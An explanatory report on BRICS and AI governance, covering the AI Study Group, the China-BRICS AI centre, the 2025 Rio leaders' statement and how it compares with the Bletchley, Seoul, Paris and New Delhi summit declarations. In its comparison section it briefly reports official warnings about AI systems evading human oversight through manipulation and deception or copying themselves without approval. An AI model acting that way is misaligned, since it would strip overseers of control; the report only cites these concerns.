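# BRICS and AI governance: the AI Study Group and the 2025 Rio leaders' statement

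## What is BRICS, and how did it take up AI?

BRICS is a forum of large emerging economies, named after the five countries that were its members until 2024: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its members' leaders meet once a year to coordinate positions on trade, finance, security and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Two of its steps on AI have drawn outside attention. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced an AI Study Group. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders adopted their first statement devoted to AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. BRICS had produced shorter texts on AI for several years before the Rio statement. How much any of these texts matters depends on what kind of body BRICS is.

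### Who belongs, and how BRICS decides

Brazil, Russia, India and China began cooperating as a group in 2006, and South Africa joined in 2011, according to Jiang (2026) in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. In the BRICS Think Tanks Council's *Portfolio of BRICS Cooperation Mechanisms* (2025), a survey by research institutes from the member countries, Walter Desiderá traces the group's political weight to the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, the four governments began to demand more say in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Jiang makes a similar argument about AI, writing that developed countries already lead in setting international rules and that BRICS members will stay passive unless they act together.

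In the *Johannesburg II Declaration*, BRICS (2023) invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to join on 1 January 2024. Argentina declined, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the Emirates joined. Indonesia joined in January 2025.

That makes ten members, and sources disagree about whether Saudi Arabia is an eleventh. Jiang, writing in July 2026, counts it as a full member since 2024, and the Think Tanks Council also names it among the new members. But the BRICS Parliamentary Forum's *Joint Declaration* (2025) lists ten countries without it, and World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* (2024) calls it "potentially" a member. The safest description is ten undisputed members plus Saudi Arabia, which BRICS invited and some BRICS bodies count. On Jiang's count of eleven, the members have about 3.8 billion of the world's 8 billion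 people and produce $29.2 trillion of its $105.4 trillion in annual output, a little over a quarter (Jiang rounds this up to a third).

BRICS also has partner countries, which take part in its meetings and may endorse its texts without being members. In the general declaration of the Rio summit, BRICS (2025) welcomed ten of them: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Members and partners together claim to speak for the Global South, which in BRICS texts means the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

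BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates each year (South Africa in 2023, Russia in 2024, Brazil in 2025, India in 2026), and that year's chair hosts the meetings and steers the agenda. Ministers for particular subjects work under the leaders, and officials and working groups work under the ministers. Members decide everything by consensus, so a text contains only what every member accepts. Declarations commit governments politically but create no legal duty, and no court or inspector checks whether governments comply.

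Records of what BRICS has done on AI are scattered across the websites of successive presidencies. When the Think Tanks Council set out to list every BRICS cooperation body, its researchers worked from the presidencies' event calendars and found 184, but they often could not tell whether two similar names meant one body or two. The choice of verb in ministers' statements also matters. Ministers "welcome" a project when they approve of it and "note" it when they are only recording that it exists.

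Nearly all the group's digital texts draw on the idea of digital sovereignty, a state's claim to set its own rules for data and technology on its territory and to build its own capacity. On rules, the BRICS communications ministers agreed in June 2025 that satellite companies should serve a country only if that country has authorised them (BRICS, 2025). According to Jiang, Russian law requires companies to first collect and store Russian citizens' personal data inside Russia, and to get a regulator's approval before sending it abroad. On capacity, Brazil's 2024 AI plan sets aside roughly $4 billion, partly for domestic data centres, and India has put about $1.25 billion into a national AI programme. India spends some of that on Nvidia chips and works with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so sovereignty in this sense need not mean doing without foreign technology.

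### AI in BRICS texts before Rio

BRICS took up AI largely through its members' communications ministers. Indian Bureaucracy's *Devusinh Chauhan chairs 7th Meeting of BRICS Communications Ministers* (2021) reports that, at a video meeting in October 2021, the ministers voiced concern about the "risks and ethical dilemmas" of AI and urged members to deal with them together. The leaders used almost the same language in their 2022 Beijing declaration. It called on members to address those risks jointly, share good practice and develop a common approach to governing AI, according to a China Daily reporter's summary in Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024).

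At the 2023 Johannesburg summit, Xi (2023) discussed AI under political and security cooperation, separately from the digital economy, in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*. He told the other leaders that BRICS countries "have agreed to launch" the AI Study Group "at an early date". Xi said the group should help members exchange information, cooperate on technology and fend off risks. He also wanted members to develop governance frameworks and standards that would make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable".

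The declaration that all five leaders adopted at the same summit does not mention AI, the Study Group or its parent institute, although its 94 paragraphs cover topics including a new working group on the digital economy, the criminal misuse of information technology, satellite data and nuclear medicine. The announcement therefore rests on one leader's speech, a detail omitted by accounts that say BRICS "set up" the group in 2023.

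The fullest treatment of AI before Rio is thirteen paragraphs that the communications ministers of BRICS (2024) adopted at Innopolis, Russia, in September 2024. They affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and asked for help in building developing countries' capacity. Their list of concerns covers privacy, generative AI, manipulated information, biased algorithms and unemployment, and ends with "effects of autonomy, and singularity among others". The ministers proposed no response to singularity, which usually means a point at which AI improves itself beyond human control.

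A month later, the leaders' Kazan declaration covered AI more briefly and more hopefully. In Jiang's summary, the leaders stressed the opportunities AI could open for economic and social development, backed a key role for the United Nations in governing it, and encouraged further consultation, including through the Study Group's parent institute. This fits a wider pattern in which BRICS members treat AI mainly as a means to growth, development and inclusion, according to a scholarly analysis of the group's declarations on a Tufts University page.

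By the time the foreign ministers met in Rio in April 2025, the discussion was focused on who should make the rules for AI. CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration* (2025) summarises the outcome: AI should develop in line with national regulations and the UN Charter, with respect for national sovereignty, under an inclusive framework led by the UN. CADE's headline overstates the text's standing, because the official document is a chair's statement, BRICS's *Chair's Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025). A presidency issues a chair's statement on its own responsibility, typically when members have not agreed on a joint text. The document is therefore good evidence of where Brazil, as chair, was steering the discussion, but weaker evidence that every member had accepted these positions.

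### The AI Study Group

The Study Group belongs to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a research body on telecommunications and digital technology. Moyo (2023), in *BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence*, dates the Institute to 2016, but the communications ministers were still deciding on its structure when they met in Durban in September 2018. They chose a decentralised model (BRICS, 2018). Each country would name an existing national body, or create one, as its local branch, and decide how far to take part. A Council of representatives picked by the ministers would make decisions and set the work programme, and a secretariat was to follow. Six years later, at Innopolis, the ministers were still encouraging members to nominate branches.

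Jiang gives the clearest account of the tasks of the group, which he calls the "AI Research Group", a different translation of its name. The group is to work on key AI technologies, algorithms, standards and uses, and to carry out joint research among BRICS countries. This brief is more technical than the one in Xi's speech. Both include standards, but Jiang lists nothing like the governance frameworks Xi called for.

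Jiang also traces the group to the declarations of the sixth and seventh communications ministers' meetings. If this attribution is right, BRICS had agreed on the group before Xi spoke in Johannesburg. The sixth meeting took place on 17 September 2020, as reported in IndBiz's *6th BRICS Communication Ministers Meeting outlines the role of bilateral ties* (2020). The seventh took place on 22 October 2021, as reported in GS Times' *Shri Devusinh Chauhan chairs 7th Meeting of BRICS Communications Ministers* (2021), 22 months before the speech.

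Xi was most probably publicizing a plan that ministers had already approved at a lower level. His own phrase, "have agreed to launch", suggests this. A remark by South Africa's communications minister at the 2021 meeting supports it more weakly. In *7th BRICS Ministers of Communications Ministerial declaration*, Ntshavheni (2021) told colleagues that officials saw the creation of "focus groups" as key to getting work done between annual meetings. Such groups were evidently under discussion by then but did not yet exist, though Ntshavheni did not mention one on AI. The communications ministers also met in South Africa less than three weeks before the summit, and may have given final approval there.

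Setting up a working group took much longer than "an early date" implies. The Innopolis declaration of September 2024, thirteen months after the speech, is inconsistent about whether the group was already operating. In one paragraph, the ministers refer to the "established" Study Group as a channel for cooperation. In another, they recall a decision to create four study groups, on AI, next-generation communications, the industrial internet and electromagnetic radiation. They note that the groups' terms of reference are still in draft and urge the groups to "start work immediately". The second passage is more specific, and it describes a group that had been agreed on but had not started work.

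At their meeting in Brasília on 2 June 2025, the ministers welcomed the Council's adoption of terms of reference for the study groups and the nomination of chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Study Group was therefore given an agreed mandate and leaders between the previous meeting and this one.

It is hard to establish what the AI Study Group has done, and no report, standard or joint research project can be credited to it on the public record. Neither ministerial declaration names its chairs, lists the participating institutions, gives a date for any of its meetings or mentions a publication. Jiang's July 2026 description covers only the group's tasks. The Think Tanks Council's survey has no entry for the group, but the 2025 edition covers only a sample of BRICS bodies. Officials discussed the Institute's activities again at a working-group meeting in May 2026, and the Study Group may well have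 met in private.

The Institute's China branch is far more visible, and its work can be mistaken for the Study Group's. At the 2025 AI for Good summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the branch held a workshop and showed its own research. AI for Good's *Global AI convergence in action* (2025) describes work on drone control, a platform that pools data, models and computing power, and a system that uses a smartphone to capture a person's movements. Chinese companies joined the branch to show a pet robot and an in-car assistant. The account does not link any of these projects to the Study Group.

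### The China-BRICS centre

The China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, which is easy to confuse with the Study Group, is a separate Chinese initiative that other members may join. By Jiang's account, it opened on 19 July 2024. In January 2025 it launched a platform in Shanghai for matching companies with partners, transferring technology and training people. An Enterprise Committee followed on 27 July 2025, at China's annual World AI Conference. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) presents a guide to the "global development" of AI companies as the centre's first key outcome. Wei Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said its purpose was to guide AI firms' expansion abroad. This aim is commercial, and Chinese firms are well placed to benefit from it.

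The other members have acknowledged China's initiative in joint texts but have not endorsed it. At Innopolis, two months after the centre opened, the communications ministers only "noted" the initiative and its invitation to interested parties, along with a Russian plan for an alliance of AI companies and Russia's code of AI ethics. In Brasília the following June, they took note of members' AI initiatives in general, without naming any.

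China controls the centre, while the Study Group answers to a Council that the members' ministers appoint. The Study Group had to wait until 2024 or 2025 for the Council to adopt its terms of reference. China needed nobody else's consent, so it could open the centre, launch a platform and assemble a committee of companies within about a year.

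## What does the Rio statement say?

The Rio statement began with Brazil, which made AI governance one of six priorities for its 2025 BRICS presidency, alongside health, trade and finance, climate, peace and security, and the group's working methods. In BRICS Brasil's *Concept Note of Brazil’s Chairship* (2025), the plan for the year, the government called for global governance of AI in which all nations, and "not just big corporations", have a voice.

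In February 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told negotiators from the other BRICS countries that Brazil would propose a leaders' declaration on AI (*Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting*). He said BRICS had to put "the state back at the center of debates" and that the public interest had to prevail over "corporate greed". A Brazilian envoy said the AI text would be separate from the summit's general declaration and would be "brief and to the point" (India Writes, *Expanded BRICS will play key role in global governance reforms*).

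The negotiators held their last meeting before the summit from 30 June to 4 July, according to BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence*. The United Arab Emirates welcomed the adoption of the AI document at that meeting, according to The Tribune's *UAE participates in 3rd BRICS Sherpa, Sous-Sherpa meeting*, so the wording was probably final before the leaders met.

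Before the statement was released, *BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use* (Paraguassu, 2025) described a draft that Reuters had seen, in which the leaders called for protection against unauthorised use of AI, to prevent excessive data collection and allow for fair payment. This was news because big technology firms, most of them based in rich countries, had resisted paying copyright fees for the material on which they train AI models. The final text kept the passage.

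According to *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), BRICS issued the statement on the evening of Sunday 6 July, before separate texts on climate finance and health. *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit* (D'Auria, 2025) names three of the ten partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, as having endorsed it.

The final text is milder than Lula's speech in February and contains nothing about corporate greed. The leaders keep a "fundamental and leading role" for governments but promise to work closely with companies, civil society and researchers. The text also omits the phrase "human rights", which Brazil had used in its concept note, and refers instead to "fundamental rights" and "the rights and interests of humanity". It is unclear which governments wanted these changes.

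### Form and limits

The published statement is roughly 2,000 words long. It has a four-paragraph preamble followed by 21 provisions in five groups. Each provision has a slogan-like heading, such as "Stick to the Facts", and a single paragraph of text.

| Group | Provisions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism, legitimacy and digital sovereignty | 3 | Role of the UN; cooperation with companies and civil society; states' right to make rules |
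| Market regulation, data governance and access to technology | 6 | Competition; data; access; intellectual property; open source; technical standards |
| Equity and sustainable development | 5 | Infrastructure; uses in development; environment; work; education |
| Ethical, trustworthy and responsible AI | 5 | Cultural diversity; bias; human oversight; disinformation; safety |
| The road ahead | 2 | AGI; joint BRICS positions |

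Official accounts describe the statement as highly important. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered it under the title *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025). *Brazil presents results of BRICS presidency* (Ferreira, 2025) reports that Brazilian officials listed it among three "historical declarations" of their presidency. The leaders themselves use a more modest word, "guidelines".

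Most sentences in the guidelines use "must" or "should" without specifying who is responsible. Where the leaders do write "we will", their promises are mostly broad, such as to "prioritize human supervision". In the last provision, they undertake to coordinate in promoting their shared approaches in international forums. Outsiders could check this promise most easily, because they can see whether BRICS members later take the same position at the UN.

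The leaders set no deadline, budget or reporting duty, and they create no secretariat. Their statement does not mention the AI Study Group. The group appears in the summit's general declaration, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), where the leaders welcome its terms of reference and "look forward to the concrete outcomes". The same declaration acknowledges an AI forum that the China-BRICS centre organised in Brasília during a meeting of industry ministers. Neither body has a role in carrying out the guidelines.

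The statement does not cover military AI. Its guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", so they do not cover autonomous weapons or the use of AI to choose targets. The BRICS leaders did not address military AI in the Rio Declaration either. The 25 paragraphs of its chapter on peace and security cover nuclear weapons, an arms race in space and cybercrime, but not military AI. The leaders give no reason for the exclusion, but one plausible explanation is that the group includes several large military powers and needs all of them to agree.

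### Who should make the rules

The BRICS leaders want the United Nations at the centre of international rule-making on AI. They write that fragmentation and duplication of governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs", the strongest language in the statement. In the preamble, they explain that a growing number of separate initiatives may worsen existing inequalities between countries and weaken the legitimacy of global digital governance. The concern is presumably that many states are not represented where the rules are made. The leaders don't name any initiative they want closed. They also recognise the "complementary roles" of regional bodies and of forums that include companies and civil society, which leaves room for groups like BRICS.

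The leaders do not explain how a system centred on the UN would work in practice. They come closest when they promise to help get two new UN bodies running, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, but they do not say what powers either should have.

The leaders are more definite about the powers of states. Under the heading of digital sovereignty, they support every country's right to set its own rules for AI within its jurisdiction, build its own research capacity, pursue "technological autonomy" and protect its citizens from AI risks. In the preamble they go further, writing that global governance of AI must itself "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". On that wording, a UN rule could not override a national law. The leaders also defer to national law or priorities in smaller ways throughout the statement, including in the provisions on open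 source, development, the environment and safety.

In the provision on competition, however, the leaders stress "the importance of avoiding regulatory fragmentation". Taken literally, this conflicts with each state's right to write its own rules. By fragmentation, businesses usually mean that a company selling an AI system in ten countries has to satisfy ten different laws.

One possible way to reconcile these aims is the preamble's call for "interoperable standards and protocols", meaning technical rules that let systems work together across borders even where laws differ. The Rio Declaration applies the same idea to national data policies. This could work where laws differ in detail, such as how a company must document a model, but it cannot resolve the conflict between a country that lets personal data leave freely and one that, like Russia, requires local storage. The leaders do not say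 which aim should take priority in such a case, but they defer to national law so often that sovereignty probably would.

### Access, data and ownership

The economic provisions are the most detailed part of the statement, and they reach beyond AI. Luiza Lobato, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, argues in the BRICS Policy Center's *BRICS Summit Declaration Includes AI as a Global Priority* that the document addresses the technology market as a whole.

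The BRICS leaders write that every country, whatever its stage of development, has the right to benefit from, develop and use AI. They call for international cooperation to ease access to the technology and its "critical components", and to remove barriers to finance for research. They do not define critical components, but advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since the United States restricts their export to China. In the Rio Declaration, the leaders also condemn unilateral sanctions, again without naming a country, and list a deeper digital divide among the effects. The AI statement mentions multilateral development banks as one way to reduce gaps in infrastructure, but the leaders do not ask any bank for a particular sum or programme.

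The leaders care about data because countries need good data to build AI that works for their own people. They want developing countries to have access to quality data on terms that are "equitable, agreed upon, safe, and secure". Because the terms must be "agreed upon", the holder of the data can refuse access. Access must also respect the law on privacy, intellectual property and national security. The leaders refer to the BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding, a separate text concluded the same year, for details. In the Rio Declaration, they add that developing countries and their citizens should share in the "monetary and non-monetary benefits" of data.

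Reuters had seen the copyright provision in draft. In the final wording, "appropriate" protection against unauthorised AI use must be in place to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and allow for "fair remuneration mechanisms". The Rio Declaration is clearer, referring to intellectual property used "for artificial intelligence training purposes" and to fair payment for rights holders.

Neither text settles the central question in the dispute between AI companies and copyright holders, which is whether a developer needs permission to train a model on published work. The leaders object to "unauthorized" use, but national law decides what counts as authorised, so a country that allows training without permission could accept the provision without changing its law. They also do not say who would pay, how much, or who would collect the money. A less noticed demand in the same provision, for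 "transparency over AI model inputs and outputs", might affect developers more. If governments enforced it, rights holders could find out whether a company had used their work.

Cardoso's report for Brazil's public news agency opened with the leaders' support for open source, meaning software or models that anyone can inspect, use and modify. The leaders encourage it so that countries can build capacity and outsiders can "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. They also favour open models that need fewer resources, which would suit countries with little computing power. But they encourage open source only "in line with national policies and priorities", and it can conflict with two other commitments. A developer who publishes training data so that others can audit it may be publishing copyrighted work, and a government can keep a model or dataset closed by invoking national security.

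A developer can partly respect both openness and copyright, for example by releasing a model with a description of its training data instead of the data itself. The leaders do not discuss such arrangements, and their text is compatible with either a fully open policy or a mostly closed one.

The last economic provision concerns technical standards, the specifications products must meet. Standards can keep competitors out of a market, for instance when certification is expensive or the required method belongs to an established company. The leaders want to prevent this, particularly where it would hurt smaller companies and developing economies. They write that standard-setting "must involve" the public sector, standards organisations and specialised UN agencies. They do not list private companies, which do much of this work in practice.

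### Social and environmental harms

The BRICS leaders expect AI to raise productivity and create jobs, but they also worry about job displacement, more intense work and threats to "workers’ dignity". They call it imperative to protect the rights and wellbeing of all workers. In the Rio Declaration's paragraph on employment, the leaders also single out women, young people, older workers and people with disabilities as especially at risk, and they commit to improving lifelong learning and strengthening social protection.

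Under the heading "Environmental Sustainability is a Prerequisite", the leaders say that AI should help to cut emissions and that those who develop and deploy it should limit its use of energy, water and materials. Despite the heading, they set no target and no condition that a project must meet before it goes ahead.

The leaders are more specific about bias. They note that women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly tend to suffer most from systems trained on biased material, and they ask for tools to find and correct errors, standards for assessing the risk and "independent audit mechanisms". They don't call for independent audits anywhere else in the statement. A related provision covers cultures and languages that are poorly represented in training data and endorses UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

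The provision on disinformation lists three dangers from realistic fake text, images, audio and video: manipulation of public opinion, "incitement of social unrest", and loss of trust in public institutions. The leaders propose media education, tools that quickly flag false content, and "clear ethical guidelines and regulations". They require these measures to respect privacy but do not mention freedom of expression. A government could therefore cite the provision to justify suppressing criticism, which can also cause unrest and reduce trust in institutions.

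In the education provision, the leaders express concern that excessive reliance on AI may affect people's thinking and decision-making, a subject less common in diplomatic texts. They want teachers and students to develop "a strong sense of intellectual autonomy".

### Safety and AGI

The statement covers safety in little detail. Under the heading "Public Interest Comes First", the BRICS leaders promise "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" and describe AI as a tool for augmenting human capabilities. They want countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks", in accordance with national policies and security considerations. They give examples only of deliberate misuse, namely fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, and say developers should design their systems so that such misuse can be detected and prevented. This is harder for the open models that the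 leaders encourage elsewhere in the statement, because once anyone can download a model, its developer can't see how people use it or stop them from removing safeguards.

The statement does not name the long-term risks until its provision on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The leaders call for a "prudent approach" in which research is ethical and deployment responsible, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", especially in developing countries. They say they fear that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" would increase inequality and create new forms of technological dependence.

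This worry is about who owns AGI. Many AI safety researchers have a different worry, that people could lose control of a very capable system whoever owns it. The remedies can conflict. Spreading the technology to more countries and companies is a response to the fear of concentration, but an unsafe system is harder to contain once it has been widely copied. The fear of losing control is instead a reason to hold a system back until its developer can show that it is safe.

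The leaders do not explicitly mention loss of control over AI. A generous reader could find it in the phrase about ultimate human authority or among the long-term risks. But they ask for nothing that would show whether humans can keep that authority. They do not call for testing before release, limits on dangerous capabilities or reports of serious incidents.

Earlier BRICS texts came slightly closer to the subject. Ten months before Rio, the communications ministers met at Innopolis and listed autonomy and singularity among their concerns. In BRICS Brasil's background article *Artificial intelligence governance in BRICS*, the presidency also raised the challenges of AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with a high degree of independence. The leaders' statement mentions neither singularity nor agents.

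### What Lula and Modi told the session

Lula spoke at the summit's second plenary session, which covered AI, trade and finance. He said that by adopting the statement, BRICS was sending a "clear and unequivocal message" that new technologies need fair and inclusive governance. Africanews' *BRICS call for IMF reform, fairer AI governance* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI must not become "a privilege of a few countries" or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. (The presidency's English version, in D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, has "millionaires".) He also said that progress was impossible without the private sector and civil society, according to MercoPress' *IMF and WB "a reversed Marshall Plan" says Lula* (2025). This position was closer to the agreed text than the one he had taken in February.

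India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued in a speech published on his official website, PMIndia, that AI governance should give equal importance to resolving concerns and encouraging innovation. His main proposal was for global standards to verify digital content, so that people could identify its source. This is more specific than anything in the statement's provision on disinformation, where the leaders want tools to flag false content but do not ask for a common way to prove where content comes from.

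Modi also wanted secure supply chains for critical minerals and technology, and said, without naming anyone, that no country should use them "as a weapon against others". The remark fits American controls on chips and Chinese controls on mineral exports equally well, and China is a BRICS member.

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called the Rio statement "a positive step" and invited the other leaders to the AI Impact Summit, which India would host in 2026. The summit was not a BRICS or UN event, although the leaders had just agreed to avoid duplicate efforts "at all costs".

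## How does the BRICS approach differ from the Western-led AI summits?

The AI Impact Summit, to which Modi invited the other BRICS leaders, was the fourth in a series that Britain began in November 2023. At each summit, governments met AI companies and researchers, and most of the governments signed a joint declaration. Like the Rio statement, these declarations are political promises without legal force. The declarations differ from the Rio statement and from one another in who signed them, which dangers the signatories named, and what they wanted from companies.

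### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK convened the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to plan for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including Brazil, China and India.

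A smaller group met the next day to discuss how to test AI models. The chair's statement, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list includes no BRICS member and no Chinese company, although China had agreed to the summit's declaration.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024 (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ten countries are the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. At its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 had started its own work on AI, the "Hiroshima process", which led to a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders in Seoul undertook to support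 the use of this code. The day after the declaration, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries, including India, issued a separate statement with the EU.

"Western-led" describes the Bletchley Park summit better than the later ones. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit with the UK, as China Daily reported. France and India co-hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as the first in the Global South. The G7 is the clearest example of a Western group, if Japan counts as Western because of its alliances.

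Jiang nevertheless treats the first three summits as a single effort by developed countries to promote agendas "aligned with their own demands". This leaves out India's role in the Paris summit and how much the agenda changed. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh traces a shift from existential risks at the Bletchley Park summit to the spread and everyday use of AI at the New Delhi summit.

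### Which BRICS members signed

The table below shows which of today's BRICS members appear on the official lists. The Seoul column covers the ministers' statement because no BRICS member signed the leaders' declaration.

| Country | Bletchley Park 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
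| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No |
| Egypt | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ethiopia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iran | No | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia (membership disputed) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the ten undisputed members, five supported the Bletchley text, three the Seoul ministers' statement, six the Paris statement and nine the AI Impact declaration. Some of them signed before they joined BRICS. The group still had five members in November 2023, and two of them, Russia and South Africa, were missing from Bletchley Park. A "no" in the table can mean that the host didn't invite the country or that the country declined, and the lists don't show which.

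China signed the statement at the Paris summit, which followed Seoul, and the best-known refusals came from outside BRICS. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but neither the United States nor the UK. The American and British governments had "very different reasons", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Hallam reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. The UK had founded the summit series, but a British spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security (*BBC's UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

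The United States and the UK, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, both endorsed the one from New Delhi. India delayed its release by a day to "maximise" the number of signatories, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the first official count as 88 countries and organisations. The list on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 signatories, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are also on the list.

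Governments that agree on little else could endorse the declaration partly because it commits them to very little. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a shared collection of safety tools, without promising to fund or join them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

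### What the texts have in common, and where they part

The table sets the summit texts beside the Rio statement. The Seoul column combines the leaders' and ministers' texts.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | Rio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | BRICS members; some partners endorsed |
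| Main risks | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Chemical and biological weapons; AI able to "evade human oversight" | "market concentration"; false information | "potential security aspects" | Misuse; AGI "in the hands of a few actors" |
| Role of the UN | Only its development goals | One forum among several | Start the UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | No mention | "at its core" |
| Companies | "safety testing" and evaluations | Work with governments on risk thresholds | Existing voluntary commitments | "industry-led voluntary measures" | Transparency over "inputs and outputs" |
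| Testing and science | Network for safety research | Cooperation between safety institutes; scientific report | UN panel; observatories on AI and work | Voluntary platform for tools and benchmarks | UN panel; audits for bias |
| Access and development | Help with "capacity building" | "bridge AI and digital divides" | First of six priorities | Central theme | A right of all countries |

The Rio statement differs most sharply from the first two summits in having no comparable warning about loss of control. At Bletchley Park, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what its developers or users want. In Seoul, ministers were more specific, describing systems that might escape oversight through "manipulation and deception" or copy themselves without human approval.

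Not all BRICS members reject the idea, however. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the Emirates had accepted the Bletchley wording, and the last three had also accepted the Seoul ministers' wording. The other five undisputed members had signed neither text, so the need for consensus may have kept the subject out of the Rio statement. Alternatively, diplomatic interest may already have moved on. The Paris statement, issued five months before Rio, has only a short paragraph on safety, which praises the earlier summits and mentions false information but not loss of control.

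The early summits also asked more of the companies that build advanced AI. The Bletchley Declaration says these companies have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing their systems. In Seoul, ministers wanted to work with the industry to identify thresholds at which a system's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. The Rio statement has no thresholds either, and it does not call for safety testing.

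By the time of the New Delhi summit, companies had shifted to a different kind of promise. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can follow its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in languages that AI developers have neglected, including India's 22 officially recognised ones, according to Jiang. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, but no Chinese company. These promises address the concerns of the Rio statement, particularly work and cultural diversity, better than those of Bletchley Park, since a model that passes a test in Hindi or Tamil could still help someone build a weapon.

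The Rio position on the UN was less distinctive than BRICS accounts imply. The Paris signatories, including France, Germany and Japan, had already backed the UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel and called for "avoiding duplication" between initiatives. BRICS added a ranking, with the UN at the centre and other forums in a supporting role. The leaders in Seoul had listed the UN alongside the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without ranking them.

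The AI Impact declaration does not mention the UN. That is hard to reconcile with the BRICS leaders' promise, seven months earlier, to promote their shared approaches in other international forums. The host was a BRICS member, and nine of the ten members endorsed the declaration. Either they did not press for their central demand or they gave it up to get a text that almost everyone could sign.

In other respects, the AI Impact declaration from New Delhi reads much like a BRICS document. The signatories promise cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase with no counterpart in the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris declarations. Those three all refer to human rights, and the leaders in Seoul added "democratic values". Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Rio statement mentions "human rights". The United States, the UK and the EU accepted that omission in New Delhi, and China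 had accepted human-rights language at Bletchley Park and in Paris. Governments on both sides therefore appear flexible about vocabulary when the text is not binding.

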